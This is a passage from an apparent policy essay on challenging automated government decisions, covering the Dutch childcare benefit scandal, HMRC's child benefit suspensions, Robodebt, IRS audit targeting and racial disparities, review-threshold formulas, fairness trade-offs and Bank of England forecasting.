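They could object and go to court, but for years that did not help much either. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the same law allowed proportionate repayment. Until then, an official who thought €420 was the fair figure believed he had no power to set it, and a judge would have agreed. Having a senior reviewer does not make human review meaningful if nobody in the chain is able to reach the right answer.

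In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government, which had already promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, resigned the next month.

### Britain and the payments that stopped first

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million a year, or 2% of child benefit spending. Some of that money goes to families who have moved abroad, so HMRC began matching claims with travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

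A pilot in 2024 went fairly well. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants while it made enquiries, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Before opening an enquiry, it checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches.

HMRC dropped that check when it expanded the programme in August 2025, and had suspended 23,794 claims by October. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that more than 8,000 of these claimants were eligible and had received no warning. HMRC had not formally assessed the risks of its changes.

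The auditors blame the missing payroll check for much of the increase in wrongful suspensions, but it may not explain all of them. If the check had again removed 12% of matches, it would have spared about 2,900 people and still left more than 5,000 eligible claimants without their money. Parents who are self-employed or don't work have no payroll record to clear them.

The travel data were also poor. They included bookings that nobody had used. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family who did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Families from Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin appeared never to have returned. A parent can easily explain such a record if asked, but HMRC stopped the money first and then sent most claimants a questionnaire, which had 70 questions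 according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*.

Published counts of the mistakes differ. HMRC first told members of parliament that 3,673 claimants had proved their eligibility, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud*. The Detail later counted about 13,700 incorrect suspensions, 9,600 ineligible families and 500 unresolved cases. The sources probably define a wrongful suspension differently, and some counts are older than others. The first figure was too low partly because it could include only people who had already proved their case.

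HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the programme. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63. A family with two children was then entitled to £43.30 a week, so an eight-week suspension withheld about £350. HMRC eventually repays eligible families, but by then a family may have missed a rent payment.

The programme still looked good by the usual measure, the return on each pound spent, which barely changes when an eligible family goes without money for two months. HMRC estimated savings of £60 million, down from the £128 million it had first assumed. That was a return of £14 for every £1 spent, when government normally expects at least £3.

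Since relaunching the programme in March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payment, and they can send their evidence online. HMRC could have afforded the extra month from the start. If each of the 9,600 ineligible families had two children and HMRC never recovered the four additional weeks of benefit, it would lose about £1.7 million, less than 3% of the estimated savings.

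### Australia and the rulings that changed one case at a time

Robodebt is the clearest failure to correct similar cases, because the government continued the scheme after tribunal members told it what was wrong. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), shows that government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with a law that based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that ministers took to cabinet in 2015 stated that no change in the law was necessary and did not mention averaging.

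Before Robodebt, the government treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate. Officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and asked employers for details when the recipient could not explain the difference. Robodebt aimed to process about 867,000 mismatches with as little human involvement as possible. Recipients now had to disprove debts going back about five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum.

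Some recipients appealed anyway, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled their debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied in each case but otherwise ignored the reasoning. If it disagreed, it could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, but The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that those decisions become public, while the lower-level decisions did not. So the next recipient's lawyer could not find the earlier rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

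The department also avoided a ruling by giving up a disputed debt. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department's lawyers advised that averaging had no basis in the statute. The department then recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case. She no longer owed anything, but with no debt left in dispute, the court was unlikely to rule on how the department had calculated other people's debts. A second challenge, by a recipient named Amato, ended in November 2019 with a declaration that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

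Outside checks did no better. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, given the information available. Ministers quoted this finding for two years. An ombudsman who tests whether the software follows its rules will not discover that a rule is unlawful. A benefits office that checks planted files against the same rule will miss the problem too.

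In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel A$1.751 billion of debts. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had originally budgeted for savings of A$1.7 billion. Recipients should get their money by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, seven years after the averaging stopped.

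Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address these failures. The Commission recommended that the agency not collect a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this. It also recommended that the agency have a system for spotting tribunal decisions that raise wider legal questions and bringing them to senior officials. The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Publishing the tribunal's decisions seems the most valuable of these measures, since it doesn't depend on the agency's willingness to look for its own mistakes.

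### What a low appeal rate can hide

Suppose a fifth of the 380 people wrongly billed by the invented office file appeals, and all of them win. The office cancels those 76 debts, but the other 304 errors stand unless it looks for them.

The office's annual report could truthfully state that it issued 1,520 debts and that appeals overturned only 5% of them. But 25% of the debts were wrong. The two figures are related as follows:

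*share of debts overturned* = *share wrong* × *share of wrongly billed people who appeal* × *share of those appeals that succeed*

Here, that gives 25% × 20% × 100% = 5%. The office would also overturn 5% if a tenth of its debts were wrong and half of the wrongly billed people appealed, or if half its debts were wrong and only one person in ten appealed. The office cannot tell from its appeal statistics which of these situations it is in, so a low overturn rate is weak evidence that its decisions are accurate.

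The success rate of appeals can mislead in the other direction, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those who get a letter. If 57 of the 1,140 people who really were overpaid also appeal and lose, the office hears 133 appeals and allows 76 of them, or 57%. A newspaper might report that most of the office's debts are wrong, which is also false.

Australia had early evidence that silence did not mean agreement. In the 2015 Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have expected most people to receive automatic debts without having responded. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

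Rechecking a random sample of debts gives a better estimate of the error rate than appeals do, because the result does not depend on who had the time or confidence to object.

Appeals are more useful for finding other errors with the same cause. The payroll clerk's mistake affected 40 people, including the cleaner. If one in five of them appeals, the office gets eight appeals about the same employer. Eight different officials might each correct one case without noticing the connection. If they record the cause of every successful appeal, the connection is easy to see, and the office can find the other 32 cases with a single search. That reduces the number of uncorrected errors from 304 to 272. The gain can be far larger when a rule is wrong, because one successful challenge may allow the office to find every case in which it applied that rule.

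### What people want from a challenge

Most writing on contestability is theoretical, and researchers have seldom asked the people who would have to challenge a decision. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors. Each read a fictional letter in which their city accused them of an illegal holiday rental, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet, adapted from Amsterdam's public register of algorithms, about the model that had helped select them.

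The sheet included a list of Shapley values, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for an anonymous report. All the participants wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but the list did not include the specific thing they had done wrong or the evidence that they had done it. One asked for "the things I have actually missed" instead of numbers. The list might correctly show that a street code raised someone's score, but that does not give her an accusation to dispute.

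The participants' interest in the model depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly did not want details they couldn't use, while those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question the weights and how the city had built the system. Some participants began to doubt the system as a whole only when they imagined that they had never rented out the home. They would then have to prove that something had not happened, as would a parent whose unused airline ticket suggests that she emigrated.

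Participants generally preferred a human reviewer because they expected a person to be able to handle unclear cases and change the result. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who might know of similar cases. Some thought that people who received the same letter should compare their cases, since one person cannot tell whether an error in her case is part of a pattern. One participant suggested that officials should talk to the flagged person before sending any warning, and stop the system from flagging her again if it was wrong. Preventing repeat flags would help the people whom the invented office clears one year and reviews again the next.

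They also agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. HMRC paid 51 people an average of £63 each, which probably would not have satisfied those who wanted compensation.

The study is small, and its participants, many of them engineers, lawyers or computer scientists, were landlords with a hypothetical problem. Amsterdam had not put its model into use by January 2024. Someone who has just lost her only income may care less about a dialogue with the reviewer than about being paid quickly. But every participant demanded a concrete reason, whatever they knew about AI, and that demand is consistent with what went wrong in Michigan and Australia.

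*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes a larger crowdsourced experiment in which explanations and a chance to appeal made a decision process seem fairer. The experiment found no such effect for human oversight, though a later study in the same thesis found one for human intervention. Both studies measured how fair people thought the process was. An office could improve that perception with a friendly appeal form and still leave 304 wrongful debts in place.

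### Software that argues

Some computer scientists want to design models so that people can challenge their decisions. Their systems store a decision as a set of arguments for and against the conclusion. A claimant can add an argument or attack an existing one, and the software recalculates the result.

In the simplest systems, an argument stands if nothing successfully attacks it. For example, the cleaner's payslips attack the conclusion that she was overpaid. If the office replies that the payslips are forgeries, that reply attacks the payslips, and the conclusion stands again until she answers. This is too crude for most files, where evidence varies in strength, so other systems give each argument a number between 0 and 1.

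One such scheme, DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues proposed in 2016, starts by giving every argument a base score, its strength before anyone supports or attacks it. It combines several attackers into one figure, and does the same for supporters:

*combined strength* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

If the attack is at least as strong as the support, the final strength is

*base* − *base* × (*attack* − *support*)

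and if the support is stronger, it is

*base* + (1 − *base*) × (*support* − *attack*)

Suppose the conclusion that she was overpaid has a base score of 0.5, and the payslips attack it with a strength of 0.8. Its score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. If the employer's record also supports the conclusion with a strength of 0.6, the score is instead 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4. She can see that only the employer's record keeps the score at 0.4, so she knows what to challenge next. If she shows that the record covers a whole quarter and its strength drops to 0, the score returns to 0.1.

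A system like this can handle all three kinds of challenge. The cleaner disputes a fact, and the woman with the loan disputes the inference that a bank transfer was earnings. The fruit picker can dispute the claim that a yearly average shows fortnightly income. If the software stores that claim separately, the office can search for every file that relies on it, which would have been very useful to a tribunal member in Australia.

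The numbers need as much scrutiny as the arguments, because the base score in effect sets the burden of proof. If the office starts from 0.9 and the claimant sends nothing, the conclusion stays at 0.9 and she owes the money, as happened to people who did not answer Robodebt's letters. If the office starts from 0.1, it has to find evidence before it can send a bill. The formula doesn't determine which starting score is right. That choice belongs to the legislature, but a programmer could easily make it instead.

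The formula for combining arguments can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a payroll record and a tax record each support the conclusion with a strength of 0.6. The formula gives them a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. That figure is reasonable if the records come from different sources, but if the employer filed both with the same mistake, it should stay at 0.6 because the second record adds no evidence. Someone who knows where the records come from has to notice the duplication.

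Nearly all the tests have taken place in the laboratory. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, for instance, had language models generate arguments for and against factual claims, then scored the arguments with methods that included DF-QuAD. Their system was about as accurate as other ways of using the same models, and users could in principle change its answer by attacking an argument. The claims came from research datasets rather than real financial decisions.

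The Dutch police have gone further with a related method that does not use these scores. When someone reports fraud in an online purchase, their system draws a conclusion from the facts in the complaint, requests any missing fact that could change it, and advises the person on whether to file an official report. This shows that software can handle structured arguments with members of the public. But the person is helping to build a case, not trying to overturn a decision against her.

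No benefits or tax agency appears to have published a trial in which claimants used such a system to challenge a real debt. An agency could run one by giving some claimants the software and others a plain letter listing the same facts, inference and rule, then counting how many wrongful debts each group gets cancelled. The letter would be much cheaper and might work just as well.

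## How public values are built into targets and thresholds

Whoever sets the base score in an argument system decides how much a claimant has to prove. The designers of a selection model make similar choices before any official opens a file. They choose what the model predicts, which past decisions it learns from, whose errors count and how high a claim must score to trigger a review.

### What the model predicts, and from which records

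Suppose one claim in the invented office has a 60% chance of being overpaid by 200, and another has a 20% chance of being overpaid by 3,000. A model that predicts the chance of an overpayment ranks the first claim higher, but one that predicts the expected sum ranks the second higher, because 20% of 3,000 is 600 and 60% of 200 is 120. Both models could be perfectly accurate, so the office has to decide whether it wants to correctly flag as many overpaid claims as possible or recover as much money as possible. Neither target helps a claimant who receives too little, because neither model predicts underpayments.

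Policy goals rarely come in a form that a model can predict. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, attribute this partly to political compromises and competing aims. Analysts therefore train the model on something the office has on record, such as whether an official found an overpayment. The invented office records 1,520 overpayments each year, but 380 of them never happened. A model trained on those records learns to find both people who were overpaid and people whom officials tend to bill wrongly.

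American tax records have a similar fault, because a model trained on some audit outcomes would partly be predicting who answers letters. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supports workers on low and middle incomes, and pays them the difference when the credit is larger than the tax they owe. The IRS conducts most audits of claimants by letter and generally disallows the credit if they don't reply. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) cites a study of these letter audits in which up to 75% ended in a finding against the taxpayer because of a missing reply, undeliverable mail or insufficient evidence.

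### Audits across the income scale

Black and colleagues avoided this problem by using about 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS chose taxpayers at random and checked their returns almost line by line. They trained several models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model could select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years. Some models predicted the chance that a person had understated their tax by more than $200, and others predicted the amount understated.

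| How the model selects audits | Tax found per year | Audits that found little or nothing | Cost of examiners' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error, simple linear model | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Chance of an error, random forest | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Expected amount, random forest | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge of the amounts | $29.4 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

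A random forest averages many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns than a linear model. When it was used to predict the chance of an error, 96.5% of the people it selected had made one, but it found only half as much tax as the simpler model. This happened because it selected people on low and middle incomes, whose errors are easy to predict but small. It selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, although the random audits showed that errors were both most common and largest among the highest earners.

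Using the same kind of model to predict the amount of unpaid tax moved audits towards people with high incomes and more than tripled the tax found. But almost a quarter of the audits went to people whose returns were in order. A tax office that judged its model by the share of correct flags would choose the random forest that found the least money.

The researchers also tried to correct the income imbalance without changing the target. They required the random forest to give people who had understated their tax the same chance of an audit at every income level. The tax found by audits fell from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion, and the top earners still received too few audits. A simpler rule, that audit rates must not fall as income rises, cost only $50 million. But changing the target balanced the audits better than either rule and also raised revenue.

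The result changed again when the researchers fixed the budget instead of the number of audits. Auditing someone in the top tenth of earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audit, so a model that picks the highest return per dollar selects almost only people on lower incomes. The researchers estimated that this approach would find $21 billion using $125 million of examiners' time. That total is probably much too high, because it combines the low cost of ordinary audits, many of them done by letter, with the sums found by far more thorough random audits.

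In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) use the IRS's comprehensive internal accounts to estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Whether audits of poorer people offer the best value therefore depends on which costs and revenues an agency counts.

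### The racial gap in American audits

The choice of target can also produce a racial gap in a system that has no data on race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits of them. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood.

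They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black and uses its slope as the gap. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the first method underestimates the gap and the second overestimates it, so the true gap lies between the two estimates. They checked these conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina whose voter records state their race.

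The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. About 70% of the gap came from differences in audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and only about 20% from the fact that Black taxpayers claim it more often. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. The gap remained among people who had understated their tax by similar amounts, so larger errors by Black claimants did not explain it.

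To find the cause, the researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants.

| What determines who is audited | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted understatement of tax from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
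| Perfect knowledge of all understated tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main selection program for these claimants targeted people who were not entitled to their credits. A model with the same target produced a gap close to the actual one, while a model that targeted understated tax of any kind reversed the gap.

Errors about credits mostly concern children. About 27% of Black claimants claimed a child the rules did not allow them to claim, compared with 16% of other claimants. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute to this gap, since a person generally can't claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest sums, however, come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit, and these owners are disproportionately non-Black.

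The target explains only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would have been 1.1 percentage points, compared with the actual 2.0. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father, which makes it harder for the system to confirm that he is entitled to claim the child.

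Changing the target would make each audit more expensive. Checking an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. In the simulations, audits selected using a model that predicts all understated tax would each find about $4,200 more, and cost about $310 more, than audits selected using a model that predicts overclaimed credits. The change would be worth the added expense to the treasury, provided the IRS has enough trained examiners.

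In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee's chairman, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings and promised substantially fewer audits by mail focused on credits. It had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the agency, confirms the reduction and describes a new scoring model and two machine-learning pilots. One pilot model would be an alternative to the existing rules for selecting EITC claims, and the other looks for doubtful business expenses.

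TIGTA found that the pilots had no results yet and that the IRS had no measurable goals for reducing the gap. Doing fewer audits reduces the number of people the gap affects but doesn't change whom a model ranks first. If the IRS had halved both groups' audit rates, it would still have audited Black claimants at nearly three times the rate of others. GAO had found no evidence that the agency had comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in its main selection program, according to FedScoop's *IRS’s AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. The IRS has also lost staff, and TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) records a cut in its supplemental funding. Both make the more expensive business audits harder to carry out.

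### Working out a threshold

Once a model has a target, the office still has to decide how high a score justifies a review. One way is to review a claim when the money the office expects to recover is greater than the cost of the review plus the harm it can expect to do:

*p* × *r* × *A* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *e* × *h*)

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is overpaid, *A* is the size of the overpayment and *r* is the chance that a review finds it. On the other side, *c* is the cost of the review, *b* is the burden on a claimant whose claim is correct, *e* is the chance that the office wrongly bills her and *h* is the harm of a wrongful debt. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

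*threshold* = (*c* + *b* + *e* × *h*) / (*r* × *A* + *b* + *e* × *h*)

Suppose the overpayment is 1,000 and a review finds it 90% of the time. Each review costs 80 and, if the claim is correct, puts a burden worth 20 on the claimant. Reviews also lead to a wrongful debt in 10% of correct claims, and each such debt does harm worth 500. The threshold is then 150 / 970, or about 15.5%. If the office ignores harm to claimants, it weighs only the cost of 80 against an expected recovery of 900, and the threshold drops to about 8.9%.

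The choice matters for every claim whose risk falls between those two figures. On a claim with a 12% risk, the office expects to recover 108 and spend 80, so the review appears to gain 28. But there is an 88% chance that the claim is correct, in which case the expected harm to the claimant is 70. Including that harm adds about 62 to the cost, so the review produces a net loss of about 34.

| Change to the starting figures | Threshold |
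|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| The office ignores harm to claimants | 8.9% |
| Officials wrongly bill 2% of correct claimants instead of 10% | 11.8% |
| A wrongful debt does harm worth 2,000 | 26.8% |
| The overpayment is only 300 | 44.1% |
| Each unit of money recovered counts as half a unit of benefit | 28.8% |

The third row shows that an office with more careful officials can justify reviewing more people. The last row reflects a less obvious value choice. When the office recovers money, a household loses it, and may already have spent it in good faith. An office that counts the full 1,000 as a gain chooses to give that loss no weight, which may be right, since the household was not entitled to the money.

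An office can also make reviews look cheap by shifting the work to claimants. Suppose it replaces the review with a long questionnaire that costs the office 20 instead of 80 but raises the claimant's burden from 20 to 80. If the office ignored harm, it would now review any claim with a risk above 2.2%. With harm included, the threshold is 14.6%, barely lower than before. Black and colleagues similarly point out that letter audits are cheap partly because the IRS chose to examine poorer people by mail and to treat silence as an admission.

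Like the rule for referrals, the formula needs accurate probabilities. When too many claims pass the threshold, the office should review those where the expected gain from review is largest. If fewer pass than officials can handle, the office should not lower the threshold just to keep them busy, though it could use the spare time for random checks.

### Two kinds of equality that conflict

A single threshold treats claims with the same risk alike, but it can still flag correct claims much more often in one group than in another. One common test of fairness requires the model to flag the same share of correct claims in each group (an equal false-flag rate). Another requires the same share of its flags to be right in each group (equal precision).

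Suppose two groups each make 10,000 claims. Group A has 1,000 overpaid claims and group B has 200. The model finds half of the overpaid claims in each group.

| | Overpaid claims found | False flags | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 360 | 4% | 58% |
| Group B, same false-flag rate as A | 100 | 392 | 4% | 20% |
| Group B, same precision as A | 100 | 72 | 0.7% | 58% |

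With equal false-flag rates, a flag on someone in group B is much weaker evidence than a flag on someone in group A. An official who treats the two flags alike will be too suspicious of group B. With equal precision, a person in group A whose claim is correct is more than five times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. Better software can't remove the conflict unless it nearly stops making errors, because the figures are linked:

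*right flags* / *false flags* = (*overpaid claims* / *correct claims*) × (*share of overpaid claims found* / *false-flag rate*)

When the groups have different error rates, the first ratio on the right also differs. The left side and the false-flag rate can then both be equal across the groups only if the model finds a larger share of the overpaid claims in the group with fewer of them. This is sometimes possible when the groups are similar, but it means deliberately missing more overpayments in one group. Here it is impossible because the model would have to find 544 overpaid claims in group B, which has only 200.

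The office therefore has to decide which inequality is worse. If a flag freezes payments or starts a long review, equal false-flag rates seem more important, because the flag itself does the harm. If a flag only moves a file to an official who might be misled by it, equal precision deserves more weight. The office should also check whether group A's higher error rate partly reflects closer investigation of that group in the past.

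Amsterdam faced this problem in practice with Smart Check, a model that chose welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city used an Explainable Boosting Machine, whose calculation people can read, and left nationality and gender out of the inputs. In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality more often than others. The developers changed how much weight past cases carried in the training data, and the gap largely disappeared in tests.

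When the city tried the corrected model on new applications in 2023, the model showed a new bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those who needed investigation. The city ended the project later that year.

New applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, a problem that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call distribution shift. A correction fitted to one set of people may not work for another. Chance can also create or hide a gap between groups in a small pilot, so an office needs enough cases in each group and must decide in advance which groups to compare. The Amsterdam pilot was still worthwhile because it exposed the problem before the city relied on the model for every application.

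### Who should set the weights

The threshold formula combines measurements with value judgments. An agency can measure what a review costs, how many overpayments it finds and how often officials wrongly bill people. But someone has to decide how bad a wrongful debt is compared with an uncollected one, and which groups deserve equal treatment in which respect, because measurement cannot settle these questions. There are four main candidates for that role.

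A legislature has the best claim to make the value choices behind targets and thresholds, since it also decides who is entitled to what. But it acts slowly and seldom states its priorities as numbers. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claimants to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement to protect the credit's funding. They also note that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize errors about credits over other errors, so although the deal influenced audits for decades, the agency chose the detailed priorities itself.

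Ministers can act faster, and parliament can question them, but a successor can quietly reverse their instructions. In 2022 the US Treasury Secretary told the IRS not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning under $400,000. The instruction set a clear priority, but by May 2025 the IRS had not settled how to calculate the audit rates, according to TIGTA, so outsiders could not easily check whether it had complied.

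The agency knows the data best and can update the figures as costs change. It also has a conflict of interest, because reviews and recovered debts appear in its accounts while the harm to claimants does not. Unless someone tells it otherwise, the agency will find it easiest to set *h*, the figure for that harm, to zero.

A citizens' panel can include people who know from experience the burden a review places on them. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed Smart Check, but the city went ahead with the pilot. The council objected to using such a model at all, so no choice of weights could have resolved its objection. Panels are also small, and voters can't remove their members. Nowak hopes to learn the weights for his aid model from people in many cultures. However, he is keeping the names of the seven criteria secret until 2030 to avoid influencing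 participants' answers, so nobody could properly debate the weights before then.

Under a sensible division of responsibility, the legislature would require that harm to people with correct claims be taken into account, and the minister would publish the figures after hearing from a panel. The agency would measure costs and error rates, and an outside auditor would check them. This takes more work than letting a contractor pick a threshold, but it is needed only every few years.

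Publishing the weights lets other people repeat the calculation. A journalist who sees that *h* is zero can ask the minister why, and a charity can present evidence that wrongful debts lead to missed rent. Claimants are unlikely to use the weights to evade review, because they don't know their own risk scores. But publication doesn't prove that the agency follows its weights or show how they affect different groups. The government had said publicly that its EITC program looked for ineligible claims, yet researchers needed confidential access to millions of returns to measure the racial gap. An office should therefore publish results by group along with the weights.

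### The case for leaving the weights unstated

Some people would rather not use explicit weights. Laws often use words like "reasonable" and "proportionate" because legislators can't foresee every case, and setting a number decides in advance a question that the law left open. A figure of 500 for the harm of a wrongful debt is an average that may fit almost nobody. For a claimant with savings, the harm might be close to zero, which would put the threshold at 10.9%. For one who would lose her home, it might be 5,000, which would put the threshold at 42.3%. The formula applies the same threshold to both, even though an official who knows both families could take the difference into account.

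Explicit rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Once a figure is in the software and the annual report, changing it means admitting that the old one was wrong. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, officials and courts applied an all-or-nothing rule for years, even when the result was plainly disproportionate. Politicians who agree that fraud checks should be fair may also be unable to agree on how much weight to give a wrongful debt, so forcing them to choose a number could break up a workable compromise.

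These are good reasons to let officials depart from the weights when they decide a case, but weaker reasons to leave the weights out of selection, because no official looks at most of the claims that the model ranks. An office that refuses to put a value on the harm of a wrongful debt still has a threshold, which is 8.9% if the office considers only its own costs. Case-by-case judgment also has hidden weights. In Dakar, officials who used their own discretion to value property left the owners of the most expensive buildings with a lower tax rate than the owners of the cheapest.

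The office can keep some of the flexibility that critics want. It can use a higher threshold for people whose records already show that the benefit is their only income, and let officials drop a review when the file shows that the review would do unusual harm. It can also give each published figure an expiry date, so that someone has to defend the figure again for the office to keep using it.

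## Forecasts, budgets and interest rates

An interest rate affects a whole country at once, rather than one person at a time like a threshold for reviewing claims. If a central bank raises its rate by one percentage point, a household with a variable-rate mortgage of 200,000 may pay about 2,000 more a year. That is five times the debt the hospital cleaner disputed, but the household has no individual decision to appeal.

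The public relies on others to challenge budgets and interest rate decisions. Members of parliament question ministers and central bankers. Fiscal councils, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, independently produce or check the forecasts behind a budget, which is useful because a minister who wants to spend more has a reason to prefer an optimistic forecast. Auditors examine how the government spent the money, and members of a rate-setting committee who disagree with a decision can vote against it and publish their reasons. But none of them can establish the correct interest rate the way a tribunal can recalculate a benefit.

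They also wait a long time to learn who was right. The Bank of England forecasts three years ahead. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compared forecasts, where possible, with figures as they stood three years after the period in question, because statisticians keep revising data such as GDP, the total output of the economy. On that basis, a GDP forecast made in early 2026 for early 2029 would get its final assessment in 2032.

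### From the model to the committee

Usually, a model produces a forecast, officials adjust it and a committee decides. After several years of large forecast errors, the Bank of England invited Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its version of this process. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, describes a full round of the process that he watched in autumn 2023.

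A forecast round begins five or six weeks before the Monetary Policy Committee's nine members vote on the interest rate. Staff update the previous forecast with new data and use short-term statistical models to estimate the current quarter and the next. For later quarters, they combine several models within a framework called COMPASS, a set of equations for how households and firms behave. Staff and committee members then adjust the results in a series of meetings, and the committee approves the forecast in the week before the vote.

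The adjustments can be large, and they often have good reasons. For example, committee members came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages more strongly and for longer than the models allowed, so they changed the forecasts for both inflation and wages. Staff record these judgments and normally add each round's adjustments to the earlier ones. A committee that adds 0.1 points in each of four successive rounds therefore ends up with an adjustment of 0.4 points, though nobody may have discussed that total.

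Members can vote against the interest rate decision, but they have no formal way to dissent from the forecast. According to Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?*, mixing staff and committee views may produce a projection that nobody believes in.

The forecast also depends on assumptions that the committee does not choose. Assumptions about future interest rates generally come from financial markets, and those about government policy come from official announcements. In February 2021, the Bank therefore assumed that the government's scheme for paying furloughed workers would end on schedule, although many people expected an extension. The government extended the scheme shortly afterwards, and unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast. In this case, officials might have made a better forecast with more freedom to use their judgment.

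### Whether an adjustment helped

Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 2.1%. Officials think it underestimates wage growth and add 0.4 points, so the committee publishes 2.5%. Inflation turns out to be 2.2%. The published forecast missed by 0.3 points, and the model alone would have missed by 0.1.

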